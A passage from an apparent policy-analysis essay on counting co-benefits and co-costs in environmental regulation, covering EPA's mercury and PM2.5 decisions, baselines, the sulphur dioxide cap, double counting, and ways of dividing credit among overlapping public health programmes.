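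EPA considered the cost and in 2016 again found the standards appropriate and necessary. In May 2020, under a new administration, it reversed the finding. Aldy and colleagues say the reversal rested entirely on leaving out the PM2.5 benefits. It required no new discovery about mercury or particles. The benefits were several times the cost when PM2.5 was included, but the cost was more than a thousand times the quantified benefits when it was left out.

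EPA restored the finding in 2023 and tightened some of the limits in 2024. In June 2025, after another change of administration, it proposed to repeal the 2024 changes.

Roberts's objection is stronger as a legal point than as an economic one. Congress set up separate procedures for hazardous pollutants and for common ones such as PM2.5, and a judge can reasonably worry about an agency using one procedure to regulate pollutants covered by the other. But that worry is about who may regulate and how, so it doesn't make the estimated 11,000 deaths any less of a loss if the standards disappear.

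### Pursuing the co-benefit directly

A more practical objection is that the government should pursue such a large co-benefit directly. Susan Dudley, who had led the review of federal regulations under George W. Bush, made this argument about the mercury rule in 2012. If the PM2.5 benefits were legitimate, she wrote, the government could achieve them more cost-effectively by pursuing them directly than by using a law meant for toxic pollutants. The economist Anne Smith had made much the same case in 2011, adding that the benefits would be more certain under a different regulation. Aldy and colleagues quote both and try to answer them.

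The disagreement is partly about which test a policy should pass. Most agencies ask whether a policy has positive net benefits. A cost-effective policy reaches a given goal at the lowest cost, but it can still cost more than it is worth. Efficiency is stricter than either test, because it requires that removing the last unit of each pollutant costs exactly as much as it is worth. Dudley and Smith could therefore be right about waste even if the mercury rule had large net benefits.

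Aldy and colleagues reply that the direct policy would give up some of the original target benefit. A rule designed only to reduce PM2.5 lets plants choose the cheapest way of doing so, which will probably remove less mercury. The rule does save money, but part of the saving comes from this smaller mercury reduction.

Suppose a rule on toxic pollutants costs $500 million a year. It prevents $300 million of harm from the toxics and, as a co-benefit, $600 million of harm from PM2.5. A direct rule on PM2.5 would achieve the same PM2.5 reduction but prevent only $50 million of harm from the toxics. The table compares the two rules if the direct rule is slightly cheaper and if it is much cheaper.

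| Policy | Cost ($m) | Toxics benefit ($m) | PM2.5 benefit ($m) | Net benefit ($m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule on toxics | 500 | 300 | 600 | 400 |
| Direct PM2.5 rule, slightly cheaper | 350 | 50 | 600 | 300 |
| Direct PM2.5 rule, much cheaper | 200 | 50 | 600 | 450 |

If the direct rule costs $350 million, it delivers the PM2.5 benefit for less money but is still the worse policy, because it saves $150 million and gives up $250 million of protection from toxics. It becomes the better policy if it costs $200 million, because it then saves $300 million while giving up the same protection. The objection holds when the saving is larger than the target benefit lost.

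Aldy and colleagues state their conclusion more strongly. They write that the efficiency argument against considering co-benefits generally holds "only if we ignore co-benefits", because anyone who prefers the direct rule on cost alone overlooks that rule's smaller effect on toxics. They are right about the argument from cost alone. But they also accept that which policy has the higher net benefit is an empirical question, and in some cases the answer will favour Dudley and Smith.

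The mercury rule could easily be one of those cases. If $6 million a year were the full value of reducing the hazardous pollutants, a direct policy with the same effect on PM2.5 would be better if it saved more than $6 million a year, which is less than 0.1% of the mercury rule's cost. Such a policy very likely exists. The reply to Dudley and Smith therefore depends heavily on the benefits of lower mercury that EPA did not price. Those benefits may well be large, but anyone making this reply has to argue that they are, because the monetised figures alone support the objection.

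For the objection to hold, the direct policy also has to be available. Aldy and colleagues point out that EPA usually can't replace a rule on one pollutant with a rule on another, because each needs its own basis in the Clean Air Act. In 2020, EPA used the objection without following through. It set aside the PM2.5 benefits when it withdrew the mercury finding on 22 May, three weeks after proposing not to tighten the national standard for PM2.5. If the direct policy is unavailable, the realistic alternative to the mercury rule is no rule, and the PM2.5 benefits are a large part of the difference between the two.

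Some critics reply that a direct policy already exists. The Cato Institute (2019) notes that the Clean Air Act has a programme for PM2.5 and other common pollutants, under which EPA must set limits that protect public health with a margin of safety, without considering cost. It sees "an element of duplicity" in claiming billions of dollars in benefits from cutting a pollutant below those limits. The evidence on health effects weakens this argument. Most expert reviews have found no threshold below which PM2.5 is harmless, as Resources for the Future pointed out in its reply to EPA, so reductions below the limits probably save more lives. Whether the mercury rule causes those reductions, or the PM2.5 programme would have produced them anyway, depends on the baseline.

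When someone identifies a cheaper way to get a co-benefit, it makes sense to add it to the analysis as another option. Analysts following OMB's circular should already include the side effects of the alternatives as well as those of the proposal. Leaving the co-benefit out of the original policy's analysis doesn't show that the alternative is better, and if the alternative never happens, the omission makes a useful policy look useless. A foundation that funds a crisis line to prevent nuclear war, and also cites its effect on AI risk, should expect some people to object that spending the money directly on AI risk would reduce that risk more cheaply. To answer them, the foundation would have to compare the crisis line's total effect with that of their proposal.

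### Co-costs

An analysis that counts unintended gains has to count unintended losses too. In a typical example from Davis and colleagues, a climate policy that moves drivers from petrol to diesel lowers one kind of pollution and raises another. Aldy and colleagues mention several more examples from the research literature. Rules on disposing of hazardous waste have increased air pollution. A regulation meant to limit overfishing worsened air pollution from fishmeal plants. A scrubber cuts a coal plant's sulphur dioxide but takes energy to run, so the plant may burn slightly more coal and release more carbon dioxide for the same amount of electricity.

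The harm can also occur away from the regulated site. In 2010 EPA set limits on hazardous pollutants from cement works. It expected the works to comply partly by using equipment that needs more electricity, and it counted the carbon dioxide from generating that extra electricity as a cost of the rule. Measuring emissions only at the cement works would have missed this cost. EPA's 1998 rule on pulp and paper mills is a less certain case. At the lower end of EPA's range of estimates, the rule increased the harm from sulphur dioxide, so an effect that looks like a co-benefit in the middle of the range could be a co-cost.

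EPA deserves some credit for these entries, but in both cases the co-cost was an increase in a pollutant that it already knew how to price. Unfamiliar harms are more likely to be left out. None of the climate studies that Davis and colleagues collected in 2000 reported any co-costs. It seems unlikely that all those policies were free of harmful side effects, and the researchers were probably looking for health benefits because that was what interested them.

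An omitted co-cost matters more than an omitted co-benefit when a policy's counted benefits already exceed its counted costs, because only the co-cost could change whether the policy passes. A rule with priced benefits of $800 million and costs of $600 million passes even if the analyst has left out other benefits. Counting an omitted co-cost of $300 million would turn its net benefit of $200 million into a net loss of $100 million. An agency that stops searching for benefits once it has enough to justify a rule should therefore keep searching for harms.

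### Counting side effects selectively

EPA treated side effects differently in four rulemakings in 2019 and 2020. Aldy and colleagues describe all four and say the inconsistency troubles them.

| EPA action | Side effect | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement of the Clean Power Plan, 2019 | Health gains from less air pollution | Included in one summary table and left out of a second |
| Oil and gas standards, proposed in 2019 | Lower methane emissions from limits on other gases | Relied on as a reason not to limit methane separately |
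| Reversal of the mercury finding, 2020 | Health gains from less PM2.5 | Left out of the decision |
| Carbon dioxide and fuel economy standards for cars, 2020 | Changes in traffic deaths and congestion | Included in full |

The oil and gas proposal is hard to reconcile with the mercury decision. EPA argued that limits on volatile organic compounds, a group of gases that help form ozone, already reduced methane as a co-benefit, so separate methane limits were redundant. A few months later, it declined to give the mercury rule credit for reducing PM2.5. Both choices supported the case for fewer limits. The car standards fit the same pattern, because EPA counted the effect on traffic deaths in favour of a new rule that was looser than the one it replaced. The first rule in the table fits less well, because leaving out the health gains made EPA's own replacement policy look worse.

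EPA had estimated that almost every major air rule since 1997 would have positive net benefits, so repealing one would normally make the country worse off by the agency's own figures. Aldy and colleagues think this gives an administration that wants to reduce regulatory costs a fairly clear incentive to decide first that PM2.5 benefits don't count, because it can then avoid reporting the loss. Agencies that want to regulate are tempted instead to count every co-benefit and give little attention to co-costs. A scope rule is useful against both only if officials have to apply it before they know what result it will give.

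In 2020 EPA proposed that every future Clean Air Act analysis include two summaries, one with all the costs and benefits and one with only the benefits from the improvement the law targets. There is a reasonable case for listing target benefits separately, since readers can then see how much of the total depends on PM2.5, and Congress can see whether a programme is achieving its purpose. Basing a decision on the second summary, as EPA did with mercury, is a problem because it compares only part of the benefits with all of the costs. A policy can fail that comparison and still leave people much better off.

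## Baselines and policies already in force

An agency that counts every side effect of a policy still has to work out how much of each one the policy causes. For example, analysts should credit the mercury rule only with PM2.5 reductions that EPA's separate PM2.5 programme would not have produced anyway. Once a policy takes effect, nobody can observe what would have happened without it, so analysts have to construct this baseline from assumptions. Two reasonable sets of assumptions can give very different co-benefit estimates for the same policy.

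### What goes into a baseline

Richard Morgenstern, an economist who spoke at the Washington workshop in 2000, identified five parts of the baseline that can change the size of a co-benefit: other policies, technology, economic development, population and natural systems. Davis and colleagues discuss all five in their overview.

Their simplest example of another policy is a ban on leaded petrol. If a government is going to phase out leaded petrol to clean the air, a climate policy that persuades people to drive less won't reduce lead pollution, because the petrol saved would have been unleaded. Without the phase-out, analysts could credit the same climate policy with a health gain for every litre saved. Lower lead exposure accounted for half of the higher co-benefit estimate for Chile, so that estimate would have fallen by about half if Chile had been about to remove the source of the lead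 anyway. Reforms of energy markets, transport and health care matter as well as environmental laws, because they can also change how much pollution there is or how much harm it does.

Traffic pollution depends on how quickly drivers replace old cars, how clean the fuel is and how fast catalytic converters wear out. Davis and colleagues complain that analysts rarely state their assumptions about these factors.

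A baseline needs to forecast which industries will grow and where, as well as how fast the national economy will grow. An economy that moves from heavy industry into services will pollute less than one that grows at the same rate by making more steel, and the harm also depends on whether the factories are near people. The baseline also needs to account for fuel prices. Davis and colleagues cite Barker and Rosendahl's finding that a different assumption about the future price of oil can drastically change the co-benefit, because expensive oil leads people to make many of the same changes that a climate policy would.

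Policies, technology and economic development affect one another, so an analyst who changes one assumption will often have to change the others. Climate policy has much less influence on population and natural systems. Davis and colleagues think analysts can usually take those two as given, but both still affect the results. The same pollution causes more deaths in a population that is larger, older and more urban. Soil can absorb nitrogen from the air only until it is saturated, and in the Adirondack mountains of New York, the number of lakes researchers expected to become chronically acidic depended heavily on how long they assumed saturation would take.

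The hypothetical coal closure from earlier was estimated to prevent 11.7 deaths a year. If an existing law would have made the plant install a scrubber that removed 60% of its contribution to PM2.5, the closure adds only the other 40% of the reduction and prevents about 4.7 deaths. If the adult population also grows by 20%, the number rises to 5.6. At $10 million per death, these two assumptions lower the co-benefit from $117 million to about $56 million a year, with no change in the plant or the evidence on PM2.5.

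According to *Why Do Studies for the Same Country Differ?*, a section of the IPCC's 2001 assessment, most co-benefit studies handled environmental regulation systematically, but their baselines generally ignored energy, transport and health regulation, as well as technology, population and natural resources.

### How existing law shrinks a co-benefit

The more pollution a government is already going to remove, the less a climate policy can remove as a side effect. Burtraw and Toman (1997) reviewed the American estimates in *The Benefits of Reduced Air Pollutants in the U.S.* and concluded that the size of the co-benefit depends heavily on how climate policy interacts with the rules for ordinary pollutants.

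Burtraw and Toman also tested this on European figures from Ekins's *The secondary benefits of CO2 abatement* (1996), which estimated the co-benefits of cutting carbon dioxide. Britain had a national target under the Second Sulphur Protocol, an international agreement to limit sulphur pollution that drifts across borders. According to Davis and colleagues, Burtraw and Toman found that taking full account of the British target lowered the average of Ekins's estimates for European countries by about a third. This correction counts reductions that a government had already promised as part of the baseline instead of as benefits of the climate policy, and it doesn't depend on any new evidence about the harm sulphur does.

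The co-benefit of avoiding a tonne of carbon dioxide also shrinks gradually as pollution law tightens. When power plants have to clean their exhaust, each tonne of coal releases less sulphur dioxide and soot, so avoiding a tonne of carbon dioxide prevents less pollution. The IPCC warned that co-benefits may be low if ordinary pollutants fall quickly in the baseline, especially where few people live. A co-benefit per tonne that was right for a country in 2000 is therefore probably too high today if its pollution laws have become stricter. Growth in the exposed population, or in what people will pay for clean air, has the opposite effect.

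Governments also loosen pollution law, as EPA proposed to do with the mercury limits in 2025. If they do, a climate policy that closes coal plants gains the health benefit that the repealed law would have supplied. Two analysts who agree about the climate policy can then disagree about its co-benefit because they expect different court rulings or election results. It seems sensible to use current law for the main estimate and show the effect of repeal separately.

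The form of the existing law matters as well as its strictness. In one of the IPCC's three examples involving local pollutants such as sulphur, the government has capped total sulphur emissions. If a climate programme reduces sulphur in one place, other activities can emit more without breaking the cap, so the total may not change.

In another, the government taxes sulphur at a rate equal to the harm that one more tonne does, say $500. A small climate programme that prevents a tonne of sulphur spares people $500 of harm but costs the government $500 in revenue, so the IPCC counts no direct benefit from the sulphur reduction. Although the tax only moves money from one party to another, the power company has already subtracted the $500 it saves in tax from its own cost of cutting carbon. An analyst who starts from that cost and then adds the health gain counts the same $500 twice. According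 to the IPCC's *Evaluation of the Studies*, American researchers adjusted their estimates for the US sulphur dioxide cap, but nobody did the same for pollution taxes in Europe. As a result, some of the European estimates from that period were probably too high.

The remaining example is a government that plans to tighten its controls later. Suppose it will require a scrubber at a coal plant from 2030, but a climate policy closes the plant in 2028. Analysts can credit the policy with two years of much cleaner air. After 2030 the scrubber would have removed most of the sulphur anyway, so the main gain is the money saved by not needing the scrubber.

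### A model with two pollutants

Aldy and colleagues use a small model to work out when a co-benefit is real. A new policy targets pollutant 1 and affects pollutant 2 incidentally. Polluters can invest in two activities, x1 and x2, which the model measures in units of pollution removed. The total amounts removed, a1 and a2, are:

a1 = x1 + γ2x2

a2 = x2 + γ1x1

Each unit of activity x1 removes one unit of pollutant 1 and γ1 units of pollutant 2, and each unit of activity x2 removes one unit of pollutant 2 and γ2 units of pollutant 1. In the basic model, γ1 and γ2 are both between zero and one, so each activity reduces both pollutants but reduces one more than the other. Polluters choose the cheapest combination of the two activities that complies with the law.

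If no law limits pollutant 2, all of a2 is a co-benefit of the new policy, since none of it would have happened otherwise. If a law already requires polluters to remove a certain amount of pollutant 2, there are three possible outcomes:

- The new policy has no effect, because what polluters do to comply with the old law already removes enough of pollutant 1. If γ2 is 0.2 and polluters have x2 = 100, they are removing 20 units of pollutant 1, and a new rule that requires 15 changes nothing.
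- Polluters do more x1 and less x2, and end up exactly at the old limit for pollutant 2. The new policy reduces pollutant 1 but has no co-benefit.
- Polluters go beyond the old limit for pollutant 2. Only the amount by which they exceed it is a co-benefit.

Which of these happens depends on how strict the new policy is, on the two γs and on what each activity costs.

Power plants are a fairly good example of a case where γ2 is zero. Pollutant 1 is carbon dioxide and pollutant 2 is sulphur dioxide. Generating electricity from gas instead of coal (x1) reduces both, while a scrubber (x2) reduces only sulphur dioxide. Suppose γ1 is 0.5 and the law already requires plants to remove 100 units of sulphur dioxide. Scrubbers are the cheapest way to do this, so before the climate policy x2 is 100 and x1 is zero.

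A new climate rule then requires x1 = 60. Switching that much generation to gas removes 30 units of sulphur dioxide, so the plants need to remove only 70 with scrubbers. The total removed is still 100 units, so the amount of sulphur dioxide in the air doesn't change. The gain is an avoided cost, meaning money saved because an existing legal requirement becomes cheaper to meet. Here, the plants save the cost of removing 30 units with scrubbers (x2).

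A much stricter rule requires x1 = 240, which removes 120 units of sulphur dioxide without any scrubbers. The existing law would have removed 100 of those units anyway, so the co-benefit is 20 units. An analyst who forgot about the law would report 120.

| New rule | Sulphur dioxide removed by x1 | Still removed by x2 | Total removed | Co-benefit | Units of x2 saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
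| x1 = 60 | 30 | 70 | 100 | 0 | 30 |
| x1 = 200 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| x1 = 240 | 120 | 0 | 120 | 20 | 100 |

In this example, every unit of sulphur dioxide that x1 removes either replaces a unit of x2 or adds to the co-benefit, never both. Until x1 reaches 200, these reductions only save money. Each unit of x1 beyond 200 removes half a unit of sulphur dioxide that no law required anyone to remove.

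Now suppose each unit of sulphur dioxide does $5 million of harm and each unit of x2 costs $2 million. For the rule with x1 = 60, an analyst who ignores the existing law will claim $150 million in better health (30 × $5 million), when the rule actually brings no health gain and avoids $60 million in cost. For the rule with x1 = 240, the same analyst will claim $600 million in better health. The correct total is $300 million, made up of $100 million in better health and $200 million in avoided cost. An analyst who added the $200 million in avoided cost to the $600 million health claim would report $800 million.

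The size of the mistake in dollars depends on how well the government set the old limit. If a unit of x2 cost $5 million, the same as the harm it prevents, the rule with x1 = 60 would save $150 million in scrubber costs, and the careless total would be right by accident. If it cost $8 million, the true gain would be $240 million and the careless total would be too low. Ignoring existing law inflates the total only when the required controls cost less than the harm they prevent. But it always misstates who gains, because power companies and their customers save money while the air downwind of the plants stays the same.

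### Regulatory rebound

Aldy and colleagues use the term "regulatory rebound", taken from Fowlie and colleagues (2020), for a pollutant's rise back to its legal limit after another policy has lowered it. With x1 = 60, plants would remove 130 units of sulphur dioxide if they kept all their scrubbers running, but they cut back on scrubbing and remove only 100.

Rebound is a prediction about what companies will do, and it can be wrong. A company that has already built a scrubber can't recover the construction cost, so using it less saves only the running cost, which may not be worth the trouble. The company's permit might also require it to keep the scrubber on. In either case x2 stays at 100 and the 30 extra units are a real co-benefit. Rebound is also much more likely when the law limits the total emissions of many plants. If the law instead sets a maximum emission rate for each plant, closing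 one plant doesn't allow the others to pollute more.

Costs can also decide whether there is any co-benefit at all. Suppose instead that γ1 is zero and γ2 is 0.5, so x2 reduces both pollutants and x1 reduces only pollutant 1. The old law again requires a cut of 100 units in pollutant 2. Setting x2 at 100 meets that requirement and also removes 50 units of pollutant 1. A new rule then requires a cut of 80 units in pollutant 1. Polluters could remove the other 30 units by setting x1 at 30, which does nothing for pollutant 2, or by raising x2 from 100 to 160, which also removes 60 more units of pollutant 2. They will choose the second option if a unit of x2 costs less than half as much as a unit of x1. Two analysts who agree about the chemistry could therefore report co-benefits of zero and 60 units because they estimate equipment costs differently.

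### The American sulphur dioxide cap

The US acid rain programme, which Congress authorised in 1990, sets a hard cap on total sulphur dioxide emissions from power plants. Plants must hold a permit for each ton they emit, and they can trade permits with one another. If a climate policy makes one plant burn less coal, that plant can sell its spare permits to another, which then does less to clean its exhaust, so total emissions remain at the cap. Davis and colleagues explain that a climate policy under a hard cap therefore earned credit for avoided sulphur dioxide controls but not for better health.

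Strictly, this holds only if it doesn't matter where the sulphur dioxide comes from. If permits move from a plant near a city to one in open country, fewer people breathe the pollution even though the national total doesn't change. If they move the other way, the climate policy has a co-cost. An analyst needs a model with individual plants and towns to find out which happens. The IPCC noted that the large economic models for estimating the cost of climate policy operate at a different scale.

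Avoided compliance costs can be a large share of a climate policy's co-benefits. Burtraw, Krupnick, Palmer and colleagues (2003), in *Ancillary benefits of reduced air pollution in the US*, modelled a tax of $25 per tonne of carbon on the electricity sector. They estimated that in 2010 each tonne of carbon avoided would bring about $8 in health benefits from lower nitrogen oxide emissions. Companies would save another $4 to $7 per tonne by investing less in equipment to comply with the caps on nitrogen oxides and sulphur dioxide. The total came to $12 to $14 per tonne, and the companies' savings made up roughly a third to a half of it.

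A big enough climate policy can push sulphur dioxide emissions below the cap, as x1 = 240 did in the example. This helps explain the gap between the two American carbon tax studies compared earlier, both from 1999. A team led by Burtraw produced the lower estimate, and Abt Associates and the Pechan-Avanti Group produced the higher one. The IPCC reported each study's results for a smaller and a larger tax.

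| Study | Carbon tax ($ per tonne of carbon) | Co-benefit ($ per tonne of carbon) |
|---|---|---|
| Burtraw and colleagues, 1999 | 25 | 2.30 |
| Burtraw and colleagues, 1999 | 50 | 1.50 |
| Abt and Pechan-Avanti, 1999 | 30 | 8 |
| Abt and Pechan-Avanti, 1999 | 67 | 68 |

When the tax slightly more than doubled in the Abt study, the co-benefit per tonne rose more than eightfold. A $67 tax cut sulphur dioxide emissions well below even the future cap, which Abt assumed would be 60% lower than the one in force. Further reductions therefore counted as health benefits rather than savings on equipment. The study led by Burtraw found no effect this large.

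Abt used the stricter baseline, which included new, tighter standards for ozone and particles that the other study left out. Those standards left less pollution for a carbon tax to remove, which on its own should have made Abt's co-benefit the smaller of the two. The effect of pushing emissions below the cap, together with Abt's higher estimates of the death rate and of the value of each death, was evidently much stronger. Applying a co-benefit per tonne from a study of a mild policy to a severe one, or the reverse, is risky when only the severe policy would push emissions below a cap.

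Aldy and colleagues point to a model by Fullerton and Karney (2018), who studied rebound across a whole economy when the regulator can choose a tax or tradable permits for each of two pollutants. A fixed number of permits holds the second pollutant at its limit as long as companies want to use them all, whereas under a tax the quantity can fall. If some of the pollution controls that West and colleagues assumed in their global estimates were binding caps in practice, part of the pollution cut in their model would instead be avoided cost.

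The estimates for the sulphur dioxide programme all date from around 2000, so anyone using them now should check whether the cap still restrains emissions. It does so only if plants would otherwise exceed it. Where cheap gas or plant closures have already brought emissions well below the cap, plants have spare permits, and a climate policy that reduces sulphur dioxide further can be credited with the health gain. If permits cost almost nothing and companies expect them to stay cheap, the cap probably isn't restraining emissions.

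### Whether to assume that people obey the law

The examples so far assume that polluters comply with the law. In practice some don't, and analysts disagree about how to account for this. According to Aldy and colleagues, EPA's 2014 guidelines tell analysts to assume full compliance with every enacted rule, including those not yet implemented. Davis and colleagues think it is generally wrong to assume full compliance. They argue that some developing countries put economic goals ahead of environmental ones, and that compliance there is unlikely to be high. Even in the United States, which has a strong history of enforcement, more than half the population lived in areas that violated the national ozone standard when Davis and colleagues were writing.

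Suppose a law requires plants to remove 100 tonnes of a pollutant but they remove only 80. A climate policy then removes another 15. The plants are still short of the requirement, so the policy gives them no slack to increase emissions again, and emissions are 15 tonnes lower because of it. An analyst who assumes full compliance will report no co-benefit, because 95 tonnes is less than the law already requires.

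The case for assuming full compliance is that it keeps the total claimed across policies more accurate. When the government adopted the original law, its analysts presumably claimed the benefit of removing 100 tonnes. If the climate policy now claims 15 more, the claims add up to 115 tonnes, although only 95 have been removed. Assuming full compliance gives a total of 100, which is still too high but much closer. Claiming the 15 tonnes gives the right total only if someone also reduces the original claim to 80. Agencies have little reason to revise the analysis of a rule they finished years ago, and a government may not like to publish a forecast that companies will break its laws.

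For deciding whether to adopt the climate policy, though, it is better to assume the level of compliance that analysts expect. The full-compliance rule will tend to leave out real co-benefits in places with dirty air and weak enforcement, where they are likely to be largest. A fair compromise is to publish both figures and base the decision on expected compliance, provided that the analyst treats costs the same way. If some companies never installed the equipment the old law required, the analyst can't count the cost of that equipment as a saving from the new policy.

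Abt's study assumed that only some areas would meet the new air standards. It found that 12 urban areas would meet the PM2.5 standard with a $67 carbon tax but not without it. The IPCC called these results "highly speculative" because there were few measurements of PM2.5 in American cities.

### Is counting PM2.5 always double counting?

EPA already limits PM2.5 and ozone through national standards for outdoor air quality. In a 2015 Federalist Society article on co-benefits, the lawyer C. Boyden Gray argued that whenever EPA counts a reduction in either pollutant as a benefit of some other rule, "it is double-counting reductions already mandated". Reductions in PM2.5 accounted for almost all of the co-benefits in the 48 rules described earlier, so if Gray is right, most of the dollar value of those co-benefits should not be counted.

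Whether he is right depends on where the reduction happens. At the time, the standard for PM2.5 was 12 micrograms per cubic metre. Suppose a new carbon rule would lower PM2.5 by 0.5 micrograms in each of three hypothetical counties if nobody changed anything else.

The first county has 14 micrograms and will meet the 12-microgram standard on time. The carbon rule provides 0.5 of the 2 micrograms it must cut, leaving 1.5 for other measures. Residents breathe air with 12 micrograms with or without the carbon rule. If the analysis of the standard has already counted the health gain from the full 2 micrograms, crediting the carbon rule with the gain from 0.5 is double counting, as Gray says. The carbon rule should instead get credit for the avoided cost of the measures the county no longer needs.

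Another county's PM2.5 is at 10 micrograms, already below the standard's limit of 12. The standard requires no further reduction there, so nobody has counted one as a benefit of the standard. The carbon rule lowers PM2.5 to 9.5, and counting that gain once, as a benefit of the rule, is correct. In a county at 12.3 micrograms, the carbon rule lowers PM2.5 to 11.8. The standard accounts for the first 0.3 of that reduction and the carbon rule for the other 0.2, just as only 20 of the 120 units counted in the two-pollutant example.

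Analysts can make this split in practice. According to the IPCC's *Working Group III* report, Abt's study treated the national standards as caps. It counted reductions below them as health benefits and reductions above them as savings on pollution control. Gray therefore overstates the case by writing "whenever". Aldy and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from their model, and add that leaving out reductions beyond an existing limit would be undercounting.

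For areas that already meet the standard, Gray instead objects, much like the Cato Institute, to claiming health benefits from reductions below a limit that is already supposed to protect public health. If he were right, the gain in the cleaner county would be worth nothing, but claiming it still wouldn't be double counting. He points out that in 2013 EPA considered a limit stricter than 12 micrograms and rejected it because the evidence of harm at lower levels was too uncertain. He also quotes a former head of the Texas environmental agency, who said that if EPA believed its own numbers, it had a legal duty to tighten the standard.

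EPA tightened the standard in 2024. Resources for the Future quotes the agency's forecast that the new limit would prevent up to 4,500 premature deaths in 2032, with net health benefits of up to $46 billion. EPA had evidently come to believe that reductions below 12 micrograms save lives. Gray's claim that the evidence is weaker at very low concentrations is better supported, since EPA itself said it was less confident in its estimates there.

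His strongest evidence of double counting concerns the Clean Power Plan, the rule on carbon dioxide from power plants that EPA proposed in 2014. EPA acknowledged that its health estimates covered both areas that met the PM2.5 standard and areas that didn't. It also said it couldn't estimate how much of the benefit occurred at each PM2.5 concentration, as it had done for earlier rules. Without that breakdown, which a single national figure for benefit per ton doesn't provide, nobody could tell which deaths the carbon rule would prevent and which the standard should already have prevented.

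Gray also objects that EPA uses "the same ton of pollutant" to justify several rules. His remedy comes from Michael Livermore and Richard Revesz, who wrote that analysts should calculate a new baseline after each new regulation and count only further benefits. This is good advice, but it doesn't support a ban on counting PM2.5. Suppose each of two rules would remove 30 tonnes on its own, but together they remove only 40 because both would close some of the same plants. If both analyses use the old baseline, the government claims 60 tonnes. If the second analysis includes the first rule in its baseline, it counts only 10 tonnes, and the total is the correct 40 even though both analyses count PM2.5.

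Double counting also has to be large to change a decision. Gray reports that the proposed Clean Power Plan had projected domestic benefits of $48 billion in 2030, with $45 billion from lower PM2.5 and ozone and $3 billion from less climate damage. Its yearly cost was $9 billion. The plan would break even with $6 billion of air quality benefits, so double counting would have to account for about 87% of the $45 billion before costs exceeded benefits. That share would have to be even higher once EPA replaced the double-counted health gains with the money states and companies would save in meeting the standards.

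## Dividing credit and cost in public health and climate finance

Recalculating the baseline after each new regulation avoids crediting two regulations with the same tonne of pollution reduction, but it requires counting the regulations in some order. Public health programmes often run at the same time, with no obvious order, and several can prevent the same death, so health researchers have had to work out how much credit each programme should get.

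### Deaths with more than one cause

In 1976 the epidemiologist Kenneth Rothman described a model in which a person falls ill once a complete set of causes is in place, and removing any one of them prevents that case. Epidemiologists often draw each set as a pie with one slice per cause. For example, if a smoker who works with asbestos gets lung cancer only because of both exposures, either giving up smoking or avoiding asbestos would have prevented it.

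The usual measure of how much a cause matters is the population attributable fraction:

attributable fraction = (deaths now − deaths without the exposure) ÷ deaths now

*Avoidable Portion of Tobacco-Attributable Acute Care Hospital Days and Its Cost*, a Canadian study of smoking, defines the attributable fraction as the proportion by which disease or death would fall if people's exposure dropped to a lower level and nothing else changed. For tobacco, that level is often no smoking at all.

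Suppose a city has 100 lung cancer deaths. Forty required both smoking and asbestos, 30 required only smoking, 10 required only asbestos, and 20 required neither. Removing smoking would prevent 70% of the deaths, and removing asbestos would prevent 50%. These fractions add up to 120%, although removing both causes would prevent only 80% of the deaths. Both fractions include the 40 deaths that required both causes.

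Rowe, Powell and Flanders (2004) explained in *Why population attributable fractions can sum to more than one* that some people have more than one risk factor, so their disease could be prevented in more than one way, and adding the fractions can count them more than once. The 70% is the share of deaths that would be prevented if smoking stopped and asbestos stayed. It doesn't give an anti-smoking campaign sole credit for preventing 70 of the deaths, because a ban on asbestos has an equally good claim to 40 of them.

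Fractions can also add up wrongly when no case has two causes. *Attributing the burden of cancer at work* gives an example in which a fifth of the population has an exposure that doubles the risk of cancer, another 30% has one that triples it, and nobody has both. A standard formula gives fractions of 16.7% and 37.5%, or 54.2% together, but removing both exposures would prevent only about 44% of cases. The formula calculates each fraction as if the other exposure didn't exist, which understates the total number of cases and so overstates each fraction. If the calculation uses everyone's actual risk, the fractions are 11.1% and 33.3%, which add up correctly.

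Some researchers want shares that never exceed the total. Mason and Tu (2008), in *Partitioning the population attributable fraction for a sequential chain of effects*, divide the combined fraction by putting the causes in order. In the lung cancer example, smoking gets 70 of the 80 preventable deaths if it comes first and 30 if it comes after asbestos. *Disease Attribution to Multiple Exposures Using Aggregate Data* proposes "causal pie weights", which give each type of pie its own share and sum to 100%. The 40 deaths that needed both causes would then have a separate entry. This seems more honest because it shows how much credit is in dispute, but it doesn't settle who should get it.

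### Two programmes that prevent 75 deaths

Programmes overlap in the same way as causes. Suppose 100 people in a district die of malaria each year. A charity that hands out bed nets would alone prevent half of those deaths, and so would a charity that supplies drugs. The two effects are independent, so if both charities work in the district, the nets prevent 50 deaths and the drugs prevent half of the remaining 50, or 25.

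Together the charities prevent 75 deaths, and 25 people in the district still die of malaria. If each charity evaluates its programme as though the other didn't exist, they claim to have prevented 100 deaths between them, and anyone who adds up their annual reports will wrongly conclude that malaria no longer kills anyone there.

The general formula for independent effects is:

combined fraction = 1 − (1 − f₁) × (1 − f₂) × …

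*Incident type 2 diabetes attributable to suboptimal diet in 184 countries* uses this formula to combine the effects of different dietary habits, because adding them would overestimate the total. According to the study, the formula can still overestimate the combined effect if the same people tend to have several of the bad habits. The malaria charities could have this problem if the families with nets are also the ones who live near the clinic. If all we know is that each programme prevents half the deaths, the combined total could be anywhere from 50, if both save the same people, to 100, if they save entirely different people.

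Even when everyone agrees on 75, there are several ways to divide it.

| Way of counting | Deaths credited to nets | Deaths credited to drugs | Sum of claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each programme compared with having neither | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Nets counted first | 50 | 25 | 75 |
| Drugs counted first | 25 | 50 | 75 |
| Average of the two orders | 37.5 | 37.5 | 75 |
| Each programme compared with having only the other | 25 | 25 | 50 |

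The average, which economists call the Shapley value, is the natural choice for an annual report because the charities' shares add up to the total and it doesn't favour either charity. But it is the wrong number for most decisions. A donor who pays for drugs in a district that already has nets will prevent 25 deaths, not 37.5. The last row can also mislead donors who are deciding whether to leave. If each assumes the other will stay, each expects 25 more deaths, but there will be 75 more if both leave.

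Interventions can also depend on each other. If a diagnostic test and a drug save lives only when used together, comparing each alone with having neither gives both zero credit. Measuring what each adds to the other instead credits both with every life saved.

### The Lives Saved Tool

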